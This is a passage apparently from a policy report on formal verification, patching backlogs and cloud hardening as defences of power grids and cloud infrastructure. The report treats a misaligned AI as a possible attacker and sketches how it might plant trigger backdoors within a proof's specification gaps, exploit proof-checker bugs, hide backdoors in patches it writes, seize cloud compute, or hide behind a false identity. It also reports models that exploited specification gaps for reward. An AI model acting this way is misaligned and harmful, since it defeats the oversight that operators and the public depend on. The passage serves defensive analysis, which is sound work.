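| A breaker opens only if the other line can carry the whole load | Overloading the other line | Sending the controller false readings of the load |
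| Only a logged-in operator can open a breaker | Commands from strangers | Logging in with a stolen password |

An overload can cut power to the town even when the proof is correct. Suppose each line can carry 100 megawatts and the town uses 120 in the evening. Someone opens A, which the original specification allows. B now carries all 120 megawatts, so its protective relay opens B's breaker and the town loses power. The controller did everything the engineers had proved it would do, but they had assumed that nothing else could open a breaker.

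Donaldson stresses that a proof checker can't find mistakes in a specification, because it only checks the proof against that specification. Writing a good specification can be hard even for specialists. Tan recalls a project in pure mathematics where experts spent a month translating just the statement of one key theorem into Lean. ARIA hopes that infrastructure operators will help its teams get specifications right, since operators know how the equipment behaves when something goes wrong.

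Gaps in a specification are more dangerous when an untrusted AI writes the code. A human programmer leaves them by accident, and an attacker may never find them. A misaligned AI could look for gaps and exploit them. It could write a controller that opens breaker A whenever it receives a secret number, and the proof that one breaker always stays closed would still succeed. The models in Tan's experiment exploited gaps with no incentive except their reward.

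The best protection is a specification that fixes the output for every input, which leaves whoever writes the code very little freedom. Such specifications are longer, so people are more likely to make mistakes in them.

### Could an AI fool the checker?

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. Thane Ruthenis raised this objection in the Kokotajlo discussion of Vitalik Buterin's forecast that defenders could hold out against a hostile superintelligence. Ruthenis considered whether people could ask such an AI for tools to check that it was keeping a bargain. He expects the AI to build tools that exploit bugs in the proof checker, or bugs in human minds that lead people to misunderstand what the tools do.

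ARIA calls the proof checker the single point of trust in a world where AIs write most proofs, and warns that AIs searching for proofs will also find the checker's flaws. This could happen without hostile intent, because an AI that earns reward for accepted proofs also earns it when the checker accepts a false one.

ARIA's example projects include a proof checker that has itself been proved correct. Researchers have already built Candle, a version of the older proof tool HOL Light that is verified down to its machine code. Lean and Rocq use richer logics, and nobody has a comparable checker for them that is fast enough for everyday use.

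Engineers could also run each proof through several checkers that different teams wrote in different languages. To get a false proof accepted, an AI would have to exploit a bug in every checker. The teams might make some of the same mistakes, but the AI's task would still be much harder. The checkers are small and change rarely, so defenders can put far more effort into each line than they could with a power company's software.

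The other half of Ruthenis's objection, that checkers don't help people who have misunderstood the specification, is harder to answer. An AI that helped write the specification could encourage the misunderstanding. Utilities can reduce this risk by having people write the specification before any AI sees the task, and by testing it against examples. This seems manageable for a gateway with a specification of a few pages, but it would be much harder for a whole control system.

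### Unproved code and faulty hardware

A verified program depends on other software, which can have flaws. In 2011 computer scientists at the University of Utah tested 11 C compilers, including CompCert, on randomly generated programs. They found more than 300 bugs, a few of them in CompCert.

One bug made the CompCert compiler translate a program wrongly. It was in the front end, which the proof didn't yet cover. Another came from the proof's description of the processor, which left out a limit on how large a number can fit in one instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions that the processor could not represent, though another program caught the error before the instructions could run. After the developers fixed these bugs, researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for further mistranslations and found none. They found some in every other compiler they tested.

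The study is good evidence of both the value and the limits of verification. Testing found bugs in every ordinary compiler but none in the proven part of the verified compiler. The verified compiler's bugs were in its unproved code and in an assumption about hardware.

ARIA wants to extend proofs from source code to machine code and eventually to the design of the chip. It acknowledges that this isn't possible today, partly because chip makers usually describe their processors' behaviour only in ambiguous prose documents several hundred pages long.

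A proof about software cannot prevent hardware from failing. If a faulty memory chip changes the stored position of breaker B from open to closed, the controller will open A and the town will lose both lines. A slow sensor can have the same effect. Breakers take time to move, so if a command to open B arrives a few thousandths of a second after A starts to open, the sensor may still report A as closed. Designers can handle both cases with duplicate hardware and enforced delays, but the specification has to mention them.

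ARIA's claim that verification can give defenders the advantage also excludes common attacks that rely on deceived staff, misconfigured systems or tampered supplies. ARIA estimates that the attacks its claim does cover account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect verification everywhere would leave more than half of that cost. The excluded attacks include the 2023 takeover of water utility controllers, which were misconfigured.

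### No code proof covers the grid

Verifying the grid's programs one at a time cannot prove that the grid will stay stable. Suppose 200 substations each have a controller verified never to open more than one breaker, and an intruder with stolen credentials orders them all to open one at the same moment. Each controller meets its specification, but the grid loses 200 lines. Whether it then collapses depends on demand, the weather, which generators are running and the settings of thousands of relays.

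Engineers could try to prove that the whole grid is safe, but their proof would apply to a mathematical model of the grid and would be only as good as that model. The model would have to predict how equipment behaves in conditions that operators try never to reach. ARIA's programme originally aimed at roughly this kind of proof. Its researchers were to build "world models" and prove that a controller was safe within them, and one funding call named energy networks as a possible use. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency has since cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand and changed the scope of the applications strand, which now includes the cybersecurity projects.

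A narrower theorem might do more for the grid. Engineers could prove that a gateway between a control room and its substations never passes on more than, say, five commands to open a breaker in any minute, whoever sends them. That wouldn't guarantee stability, but it would slow an intruder with stolen credentials and give staff time to notice. But operators sometimes have to disconnect many customers quickly to save the rest of the grid, as they did in Texas in 2021. A limit strict enough to stop an attacker could also block the operators, and an attacker would try to use any emergency override.

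## Can faster patching keep up with faster discovery of flaws?

Proofs and Rust translations will take years to reach most of the software that utilities already run. Until then, vendors have to fix that software one flaw at a time, and operators have to install each fix. AI systems now find flaws much faster than people did, and attackers can use the same systems. A patch therefore helps only if operators install it before an attacker exploits the flaw.

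### PHP2Shell, from discovery to installation

On 21 October 2026 the PHP Foundation announced two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger corrupt a web server's memory and take control of it. PHP doesn't operate breakers or pumps, but a utility may use it for its bill-payment site, and most attacks on plants start in office systems.

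AI shortened discovery more than any other step. Sundararajan's *Black October* traces the first warnings about such an attack to 2004, but for two decades nobody could make it work. The company Calif succeeded in early August 2026 with a combination of OpenAI's models and human expertise, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on reporting by WIRED and the Guardian. OpenAI and the Google-owned security company Wiz later found the flaws independently with AI tools.

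Calif and Wiz alerted the PHP Foundation, but details of the attack leaked before a fix was ready. Volunteers did much of the repair work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the process slow and manual, and doubted that it could cope with the flaws still to come (Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026)). PHP's developers released the patch on 21 October, about eleven weeks after Calif built its attack. It didn't cover older versions of PHP, so volunteers had to prepare separate updates for those. Two days after releasing the patch, the developers announced a related flaw that affected even fully patched servers.

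Releasing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. In 2025, researchers quickly recreated hundreds of flaws from public information, according to *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security. With the PHP2Shell flaw, attackers didn't wait for the patch. Cloudflare, whose network shields many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit it in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day.

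Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell therefore began before the flaw was disclosed. This is an extreme case, because so many websites use PHP and the details leaked. Attackers would probably take longer to exploit a flaw in an uncommon PLC. Many of the attempts may also have failed. By 24 October the PHP Foundation knew of no successful attack, although Amazon's threat researchers said attackers were exploiting the flaw broadly.

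Testing and installation were slow too. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution while staff applied updates. The US National Security Agency was still installing patches on 17 November, 27 days after the release.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

AI can both find flaws and write fixes for them. DARPA tested both abilities in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Without human help, the seven finalist teams' systems searched 54 million lines of open-source code in which DARPA had planted 63 flaws.

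Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent of all the flaws, or 80 per cent of those found), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Any one system probably did worse. Some accounts, such as Cybersecurity Dive's, give 77 and 61 per cent because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number.

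A year earlier, in the semifinal, the teams had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent. In the final they took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote 11 patches for them.

The 45 minutes cover only writing the patch. DARPA knew where it had put each flaw, but the maintainer of a real program has to work out whether a report is genuine and whether the proposed fix breaks something else. AI's effect on those steps is much less clear.

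### Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced these steps on a far larger scale. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to organisations that maintain important software, including a group of named launch partners and more than 40 others. With *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some power and water organisations.

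Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the original partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in roughly the first month. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these serious ones and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as claimed.

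By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 per cent. Researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, so many fixes were not yet due. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average probably leaves out the 455 unpatched flaws, in which case the true average is longer.

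The share of flaws fixed stayed low over the following months. In June the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, or 6 per cent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger almost five months into the project. Of 26,153 findings, Anthropic had passed about a tenth to maintainers, and the ledger listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, or 1.6 per cent of the findings.

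Most of the findings had therefore not reached a maintainer, because people have to check each one first. Anthropic reported roughly 500 a month to maintainers over those five months. At that pace, reporting the other 23,600 would take nearly four years.

Some of the flaws may not be worth fixing. Among those for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings, more than were listed as fixed in the ledger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about flaws, but he used Anthropic's published records. Schneier called the data fishy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and objected that outsiders have to take the company's word for the details.

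Companies that own their code fix it much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview helped it find in one version of its Firefox browser. Businesses using another Anthropic tool on their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A manufacturer of control equipment, with paid programmers and its own code, could probably work at a similar speed. Its customers would still have to install the patches, and Anthropic doesn't report how many users have installed any of the Glasswing fixes.

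### How many flaws stay open

If people find λ flaws a month and each stays open for T months on average before operators install a fix, the average number open is N = λ × T. This formula, known in queueing theory as Little's law, holds once these averages are stable.

Suppose researchers find 20 flaws a month in the software a utility uses, and the utility takes three months on average to install each fix. Then about 60 known flaws are unpatched at any time. If AI raises discovery tenfold, to 200 a month, and halves the installation time to six weeks, the number unpatched rises to 200 × 1.5 = 300, five times as many. To get back to 60, the utility would have to install each fix in nine days on average.

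A tenfold rise in flaw discovery is realistic. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 170 flaws in October 2025 and a record of about 1,400 in October 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The research group Epoch AI counts about 600 critical flaws in a typical month at some of the largest technology providers and open-source projects, up from a couple of dozen a few years ago.

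The formula also assumes that maintainers can keep pace with new reports, however long each fix takes. If they can't, the queue and the wait both grow every month. In the Glasswing ledger, about 2,100 reported flaws were waiting after five months, so the queue had grown by about 420 a month while maintainers fixed about 40.

A surge in discoveries can't last forever, because old software contains a limited number of flaws. Suppose the utility's software has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and programmers add 20 new ones each month. Before AI, researchers found 2 per cent of the undiscovered flaws a month, which is also 20, so the number stayed the same. With AI, they find 20 per cent a month. The table shows what happens if installing patches takes six weeks from then on.

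| Time since AI arrived | Flaws still hidden | Found per month | Known and unpatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just before | 1,000 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 months | 590 | 120 | 190 |
| 6 months | 370 | 75 | 140 |
| 1 year | 180 | 36 | 65 |
| 2 years | 110 | 21 | 33 |

The number of unpatched flaws peaks at almost 200 after two or three months. Discovery is already slowing by then, which keeps the number from reaching 300. After about 13 months it is back to its old level of 60, and it eventually settles at 30. In the long run researchers can't find flaws faster than programmers add them, so the number of unpatched flaws depends only on how many new ones programmers write and how quickly operators install fixes. The hidden flaws, which an attacker might find first, fall from 1,000 to 100.

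Jake Williams, of the security company Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that more old flaws will surface, but "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit."

Better AI models could delay the decline, because each one may find flaws that its predecessor missed. The 271 flaws Mozilla found were more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. In the table's terms, a new model increases the number of hidden flaws that researchers can find. The backlog falls permanently only when models stop finding many new flaws in old code, or when vendors check new code with the best available model before release.

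The timing also depends on who gets the best models first. A misaligned AI could search the same software as the defenders, and their count would leave out any flaws it found and kept secret. Early access like that Anthropic gave its partners lets defenders start work on hidden flaws before most attackers can. Testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in June that attackers were probably already using unknown flaws they had developed with AI.

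### Waiting for the next planned outage

Six weeks is optimistic for patching a power station. Installing a patch often means restarting the computer, and a control server can't restart while the turbine it supervises is running unless a spare takes over. The equipment maker may have to confirm that the patch works with its control software, and engineers need to try it on a test system first. Many plants therefore save their patches for planned maintenance outages, which operators schedule for seasons of low demand. A nuclear reactor usually stops for refuelling only every 18 to 24 months.

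If a plant stops once a year and patches arrive at random times, the average patch waits 26 weeks for the next stop. Suppose reporting a flaw takes one week, fixing it two and testing the patch two. The whole process then takes 31 weeks. If AI halves the time for everything except the wait, the total falls to 28.5 weeks, only 8 per cent less.

Government deadlines require much faster patching. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal agencies three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws, two weeks for many others and up to two months for the least serious, Satter (2026) reported for Reuters. The directive doesn't bind private utilities. While officials were still considering the three-day limit, Kecia Hoyt of the security firm Flashpoint told Satter (2026) that it was "simply impossible for some environments." US officials are also losing patience with the argument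 that some systems can never be stopped for patching, according to Breaking Defense's *Why patching networks against cyberattacks is 'very scary'* (2026), though they were talking mostly about military networks.

Plants can reduce the risk without shutting down. Where a control system has a spare server, engineers can patch the spare, switch over to it and then patch the original. They can also block an attack before it reaches the flawed machine. Cloudflare turned on a filter against PHP2Shell about nine hours before the public announcement, protecting its customers' sites before anyone had patched them. A gateway in front of a plant could block attacks in the same way if its owner knows what the attack looks like and the attacker has no other route in.

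The patching backlog in many plants also began long before AI, and some equipment will never get a patch. Jonathon Ellison of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the more immediate problem for many organisations is the known weaknesses left in their networks after years of underinvestment (Nextgov, *AI advances are pushing governments to treat cyberattacks as routine*, 2026).

### When the update does the damage

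Installing updates quickly has its own dangers. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 pushed bad data to millions of computers (Associated Press, *CrowdStrike blames 'undetected error' for outage that grounded thousands of flights*, 2024). Staff had to repair the machines by hand, and US Social Security offices closed for the day (Government Executive, *Biden briefed on CrowdStrike IT outage as multiple federal systems impacted*, 2024). CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the update to a small group of computers first.

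The United States had a run of outages in November 2026. According to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, the Financial Times reported that officials and experts thought the rush to fix flaws found by AI could be contributing. Senator Mark Warner blamed pressure on organisations to patch immediately and often all at once. Stanciuc relays a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress much the same, but neither Stanciuc's outlet nor Reuters could confirm the report.

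The causes that the organisations gave in public support this explanation in only one case.

| Outage, November 2026 | Stated cause |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft email and Teams, from 12 November | A hidden defect that Microsoft introduced with a fix in July |
| Nationwide halt to flights, 13 November | Too much data from routers in Texas and Arkansas |
| JPMorgan Chase banking, 16 November | A software bug in the bank's own hardware |
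| Apple iCloud and Apple Pay, 17 November | An internal update |
| NSA internal network, 17 November | Systems that failed to restart after PHP patches |

Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying of the NSA outage that systems were "not coming back as expected" after upgrades. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found no other outage with an explicit public link to AI. The organisations could be hiding embarrassing causes, but Microsoft's account is detailed and doesn't describe a hasty patch.

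Microsoft rolled out the July fix to its servers in stages over several weeks, and it caused no trouble for more than three months. Its load tests used weaker machines than many of the real servers, so they missed a defect that was worse on newer ones (Exame's *Por que o Outlook caiu?* (2026)). On 12 November the servers stopped responding when reduced capacity coincided with extra traffic from Teams and the daily peak in North America, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026). Engineers had to take each server through five steps to recover it (El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026)). A staged release would have caught CrowdStrike's bug within minutes, but it didn't catch this defect, which appeared only under a rare load.

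Grids also go through rare loads, so a patch installed in spring might first fail in a summer heatwave, when losing a control server would do the most harm. If many utilities had installed it on the same night, they could fail together, which would give an attacker the disruption it wanted without an attack.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, accepts that faster patching may cause more outages but considers it vital anyway (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). Whether he is right about a particular machine depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose an untested patch has a 1 in 200 chance of stopping a plant for a day, and a week of testing cuts that to 1 in 1,000. Testing then prevents 0.004 days of outage on average. If a successful attack would stop the plant for ten days, the week's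 delay causes more downtime on average than it prevents once the chance of such an attack during that week exceeds 1 in 2,500.

For a public web server running PHP in late October 2026, the chance was surely higher than that, so immediate patching made sense. For a PLC behind a one-way gateway, it may be much lower, and the plant has time to test the patch first. Utilities would therefore do best to patch quickly where their networks meet the internet and more carefully near the equipment. The example also treats all outages alike. Engineers can undo a bad update, but an intruder who got in before the patch may still be there afterwards, which matters most if the attacker wants lasting control.

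The pressure for speed could also lead utilities to let AI write and install patches with little human review. Brockman has suggested that governments might have to repair other people's servers. If the AI writing the patches were misaligned, it could hide a backdoor for itself in each one, and the update system would deliver it to every customer. Human reviewers might miss it, especially if they had to check hundreds of patches a month. A proof checker could reject any patch that broke a program's specification, but almost no plant software has a specification.

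## How far would hardening protect cloud infrastructure?

Many hardening measures are easier for cloud providers than for power companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which by most market estimates sell around 60 per cent of the world's rented cloud infrastructure, write much of their own software, can update their servers centrally within days, and can afford formal proofs that code meets its specification. The American grid has thousands of owners, who mostly buy their equipment from other companies.

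Concentration also means that one failure can affect more organisations. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a review of AI and critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, lists cloud providers and update channels among the dependencies that can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same risk.

Suppose 20 utilities run their own servers, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control of them in a given year. If all 20 move to one provider with a 0.1 per cent chance of losing control, the average number of utilities that lose control each year falls from 0.2 to 0.02. But the chance that ten or more lose control in the same year rises from about 2 in a quadrillion to 1 in 1,000. Real utilities already share suppliers, so their risks are not fully independent even before the move. Still, an attacker who wants a very large blackout may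 prefer that they all use one provider.

### Compute and leverage

A misaligned AI needs computers to run on, which gives it a reason to attack cloud providers that doesn't apply to water utilities. With a stolen cloud account, it could start servers within minutes and leave the account's owner with the bill. Controlling the provider itself would be more useful, because the AI could hide its machines from the provider's records and threaten every customer.

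An AI may also start inside the cloud, as a program on a rented machine. Providers already have defences for this case because they assume that some customers are hostile. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank work on AI security. The experts ranked the study of AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness. The ranking reflects the experts' opinions, and some of the researchers disclose working for companies that sell related services.

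### Proofs at Amazon

Amazon has gone furthest with proofs at the layer that separates customers. Its older hypervisor decided which virtual machines to run and kept them isolated from each other, but it also contained device drivers and business logic, which made it very hard to prove correct. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how engineers moved the enforcement of isolation into a small separate Rust program, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The hypervisor still creates and schedules virtual machines, but it can access their memory only through the engine, which checks every request.

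An intruder who took over the rest of the hypervisor therefore could not read a customer's data. The intruder could probably still stop the customer's machine, because the hypervisor controls scheduling.

The main theorem is about keeping one customer's data secret from another. Suppose two servers differ only in a password in customer A's memory, and they look the same to customer B. Amazon's engineers proved that B still can't tell them apart after any operation the proof covers. If an operation copied even one letter of the password to a place B could read, the servers would look different to B and the proof would fail.

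The models and proofs run to 330,000 lines, which Amazon describes as comparable in scale to the seL4 project, but they don't yet cover everything. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, they cover the core operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and they assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. A processor flaw that leaks data between customers would violate the hardware assumption. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the proof, list PCI device management among the parts still to come. PCI is the standard connection for add-on hardware, including the graphics chips that run large AI models, so the gap affects the machines that an AI would most want to take over.

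The engine runs only on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, and the first of these are general-purpose machines. For now, the evidence comes from Amazon, though Saidi says the company plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs.

### Who may do what

Amazon has also formally verified software in the identity layer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that a single authorisation engine decides whether to allow each request to its services, more than 1.2 billion a second. An error there could expose every customer's data at once. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon spent four years replacing the engine with a verified one, which it put into service in 2024.

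The new engine has about 2,750 lines of code in Dafny and roughly five times as many lines of specification and proof. The engineers proved, among other properties, that a rule denying access always overrides a rule allowing it. The specification also had to match the old engine's behaviour, even where it was undocumented, because customers relied on it. Through 2023 Amazon ran both engines side by side on real requests. The comparison exposed rare mismatches caused by mistakes in the specification, which no proof could have caught. It took eight versions before the engines agreed on 10^15 requests, about 12 days of traffic at a billion a second.

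Even a correct engine will enforce a customer's careless rule, such as one that lets anyone read a utility's storage folder. Amazon's Zelkova tool addresses this by translating access rules into logical formulas and checking all possible requests at once, according to AWS. The same kind of check could confirm that no rule lets a particular AI agent create new machines or grant itself more access.

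Amazon has checked its storage service, S3, less thoroughly. Engineers model a design as a set of communicating parts, and a program searches the possible orders of events for any that would break the design's rules. Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that this removed several design errors before Amazon changed how S3 keeps its copies of data consistent. The method checks only the design, so programmers can still introduce mistakes in the code.

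Proofs also take work to maintain. According to Donaldson, Amazon's engineers found that their proofs became more fragile as the authorisation code grew, eventually delaying releases.

### Flaws in memory-safe software

Each virtual machine also needs a virtual machine monitor, a program that imitates its disk, network card and other devices. Amazon wrote its open-source monitor, Firecracker, in Rust. Brooker and Desai report that Amazon's team also proved key properties of the code that handles messages between a customer's virtual machine and these imitation devices.

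*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found a memory flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor that was written in a memory-safe language and already in production use. The flaw was in an unsafe operation, which such programs can't avoid using. A hostile customer could exploit it to write outside the permitted memory on the host computer and easily crash the host. Mythos Preview failed to turn the flaw into a full takeover.

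On the same day, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced a fix for an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker that Anthropic had reported. It may be the same flaw, although Carlini and colleagues described theirs as unpatched. The Firecracker flaw was in an optional way of connecting devices that is off by default, and AWS said that none of its services were affected. But it was in the part of the program where the team had concentrated its proofs, which evidently didn't cover the property that failed.

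Another Firecracker flaw, from January 2026, was in its "jailer", a second program that confines an attacker who escapes from a virtual machine. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes how an attacker could misuse a file that points to another file to make the jailer overwrite files on the host. The flaw didn't involve memory, and Rust's checks don't prevent that kind of mistake.

Firecracker also relies on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, which is mostly written in C. Wilhelm (2021), a Google security researcher, described an escape from KVM when almost all large providers except Microsoft's Azure used it. In July 2026 Hyunwoo Kim published another escape, called Januscape, which exploits a use-after-free bug that had been in the code since August 2010 (Paganini (2026), in *Januscape*). Kim had shown it in a Google contest that pays up to $250,000 for a full escape. According to SecurityWeek,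 Januscape is a major threat to shared clouds that use Intel or AMD chips and let customers run virtual machines inside virtual machines.

Linux developers released the fix on 4 July, two days before the attack became public. Providers that build their own version of Linux could install it immediately. Cozystack, a smaller cloud platform, warned users in its *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) that its operating system, Talos Linux, had no fixed release yet. Central patching therefore mainly benefits the largest firms, and an AI looking for compute could target the others.

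### A signing key from 2016

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to China began reading email at about 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments, without breaking the isolation between virtual machines. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token, a short message stating who the user is, signed with a secret key. Other services accept any token with a valid signature. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could forge tokens for other users without knowing their passwords.

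The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board published its findings on the intrusion in 2024. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. It stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement contributed to an outage. A separate mistake made its business email accept tokens signed with a consumer key. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for more detailed logs than most customers had. Microsoft never established how the group got the key.

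A verified authorisation engine would not have helped. Its proof covers which requests to allow from a given user, but a forged token makes the engine identify the wrong user. A stolen signing key is especially useful to an attacker who wants lasting control, since each request looks legitimate and the owner may not know about the theft.

Providers can keep keys in special hardware that signs messages but never releases the key, and replace the keys automatically every few weeks or months. Microsoft moved its token-signing keys into such hardware after hackers used a stolen one in 2023. Those hackers could use the key from anywhere. With the keys in hardware, an intruder in the signing system could still have a false token signed, but would lose that ability once removed.

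Overly broad permissions can lead to similar damage without any theft. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) gives the example of Vercel, a web-hosting company that attackers breached through an outside AI tool with too much access. A misaligned AI inside such a tool would already have that access.

### Tampered packages

Cloud software contains thousands of packages that other people maintain. Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, gives the example of the password manager company Bitwarden, which shipped a backdoor because someone had compromised a package it depended on. Runtime Verification writes that in cases like these the code "did what it was written to do." Memory safety does not prevent such attacks, because a malicious package written in Rust can be memory-safe.

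The XZ Utils case of 2024 shows how patient such an attacker can be. A contributor spent about two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained this compression library, then added a backdoor that would have affected remote logins on many Linux servers. A Microsoft engineer found it before most systems had installed it, because logins were taking half a second too long. An AI could maintain hundreds of false identities at the same time, though each would need a plausible history.

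Providers can reduce the risk by building packages from source themselves, checking that independent builds give identical results and delaying new versions for a few days, though the delay also slows patching. Formal proof helps only where someone has specified what the package may and may not do, for example that a compression library must never open a network connection.

### When the control plane fails

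A fault in Amazon's control plane on 20 October 2025 disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites in several countries. According to Amazon's public account, it began in Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. Automatic programs maintained the list of network addresses at which customers could find the database. One program was running late and installed an old list over a newer one. Another then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses, so nothing could find the database even though it was still running.

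Engineers restored the list in under three hours, but by then the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. Full recovery took about 14 hours.

Brooker and Desai rank metastable failures, which continue after their cause has gone, among the most important causes of cloud outages. They say that traditional formal methods don't capture these failures well, because nothing forbidden happens at any single step. Their teams have turned to simulations, which they describe as expensive and at an early stage. Design checking can find errors like the first, in which two programs acted in an unlucky order, but only in the parts of a system that engineers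 choose to model.

The cloud outages of October 2025 showed that a small change in the right place can have an enormous effect. A misaligned AI that wanted disruption could try to make such a change, but this would be a poor way to gain lasting control, and the AI might shut itself off if it ran on the same provider.

### Utilities in the cloud

Most large power companies still run the control systems for their main grid on their own computers, partly because American security standards assume the utility owns its equipment. Cloud control has come first to smaller utilities and customers' devices. Some small water utilities rent control software (SCADA) that their supplier hosts, and makers of solar equipment and batteries manage the products they sell through their own online services. Octopus Energy, a British supplier, uses its cloud-based Kraken platform to schedule the charging of customers'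 cars.

Cloud hosting can improve security for a small utility. A provider's staff will patch the server and watch it at night, which a water company with three employees can't do. But an intruder who takes over the hosting company, or logs in as one of its administrators, can send valid commands to every customer's systems.

Switching many small devices at once can affect the grid even if no single device matters. If one service controlled 300,000 home car chargers of 7 kilowatts each, switching them all on together would add 2,100 megawatts of demand, more than the sudden loss of 1,800 megawatts that Britain's grid operator plans for. British rules require chargers to wait for a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before acting on a scheduled change, which would limit the increase to about 3.5 megawatts a second. The charger applies this delay itself, whatever the cloud sends, but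 an attacker who could also replace the chargers' software could remove the delay.

A pumping station that waits for instructions from the cloud could stop during an outage in Virginia, while one whose PLC can run offline would keep pumping.

### Which layers could be secure in a few years?

| Layer | Plausible by about 2030 | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walls between customers | Proved on the largest providers' newer servers | Devices, hardware flaws, older servers, smaller providers |
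| Access decisions | Proved at more providers | Careless rules, forged identities |
| Keys and credentials | Signing keys held in hardware and replaced automatically | Deceived staff, over-powerful accounts |
| Packages | Better checks on where code came from | Trusted contributors who turn out to be hostile |
| Control plane | Proofs or design checks for selected parts | Overload, and valid commands from an intruder |

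Even the first row will take time, because providers replace hardware much more slowly than they patch software. More than half of the processor capacity Amazon adds is now Graviton, according to InfoQ (2026). If half of all new servers had the isolation engine, servers lasted six years and the total number of servers stayed constant, about a quarter of servers would have it after three years, or more if the total grew. Amazon could reach the first row sooner by moving its most sensitive customers to these servers first.

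By 2030, it will probably be much harder for an AI to break out of its own virtual machine at the best providers. Hardening will do little to stop an AI that has stolen an administrator's credentials, so limiting what any one account can do and requiring a second person's approval for the most dangerous commands may protect more than further proofs that the software is correct.

Central control also lets a cloud provider delete all of a rogue AI's machines within minutes once it knows which they are, an advantage that grid operators lack. Finding those machines is harder, and better isolation doesn't help. Amazon designed its system so that its own staff can't see into customers' machines, and Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked hardware that hides running programs as fourth in importance for protecting AI systems. These protections would also shield a misaligned AI that had rented its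 servers under a false name, so the provider would have to recognise it from payment records, network traffic and computing use.

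## Which old systems will hardening not reach in time?

Cloud providers replace their servers about every six years, but the controller in a pumping station may run for twenty. During that time its owner can seldom rewrite its software or prove anything about it, and in some cases can't patch it.

### Why a controller stays for decades

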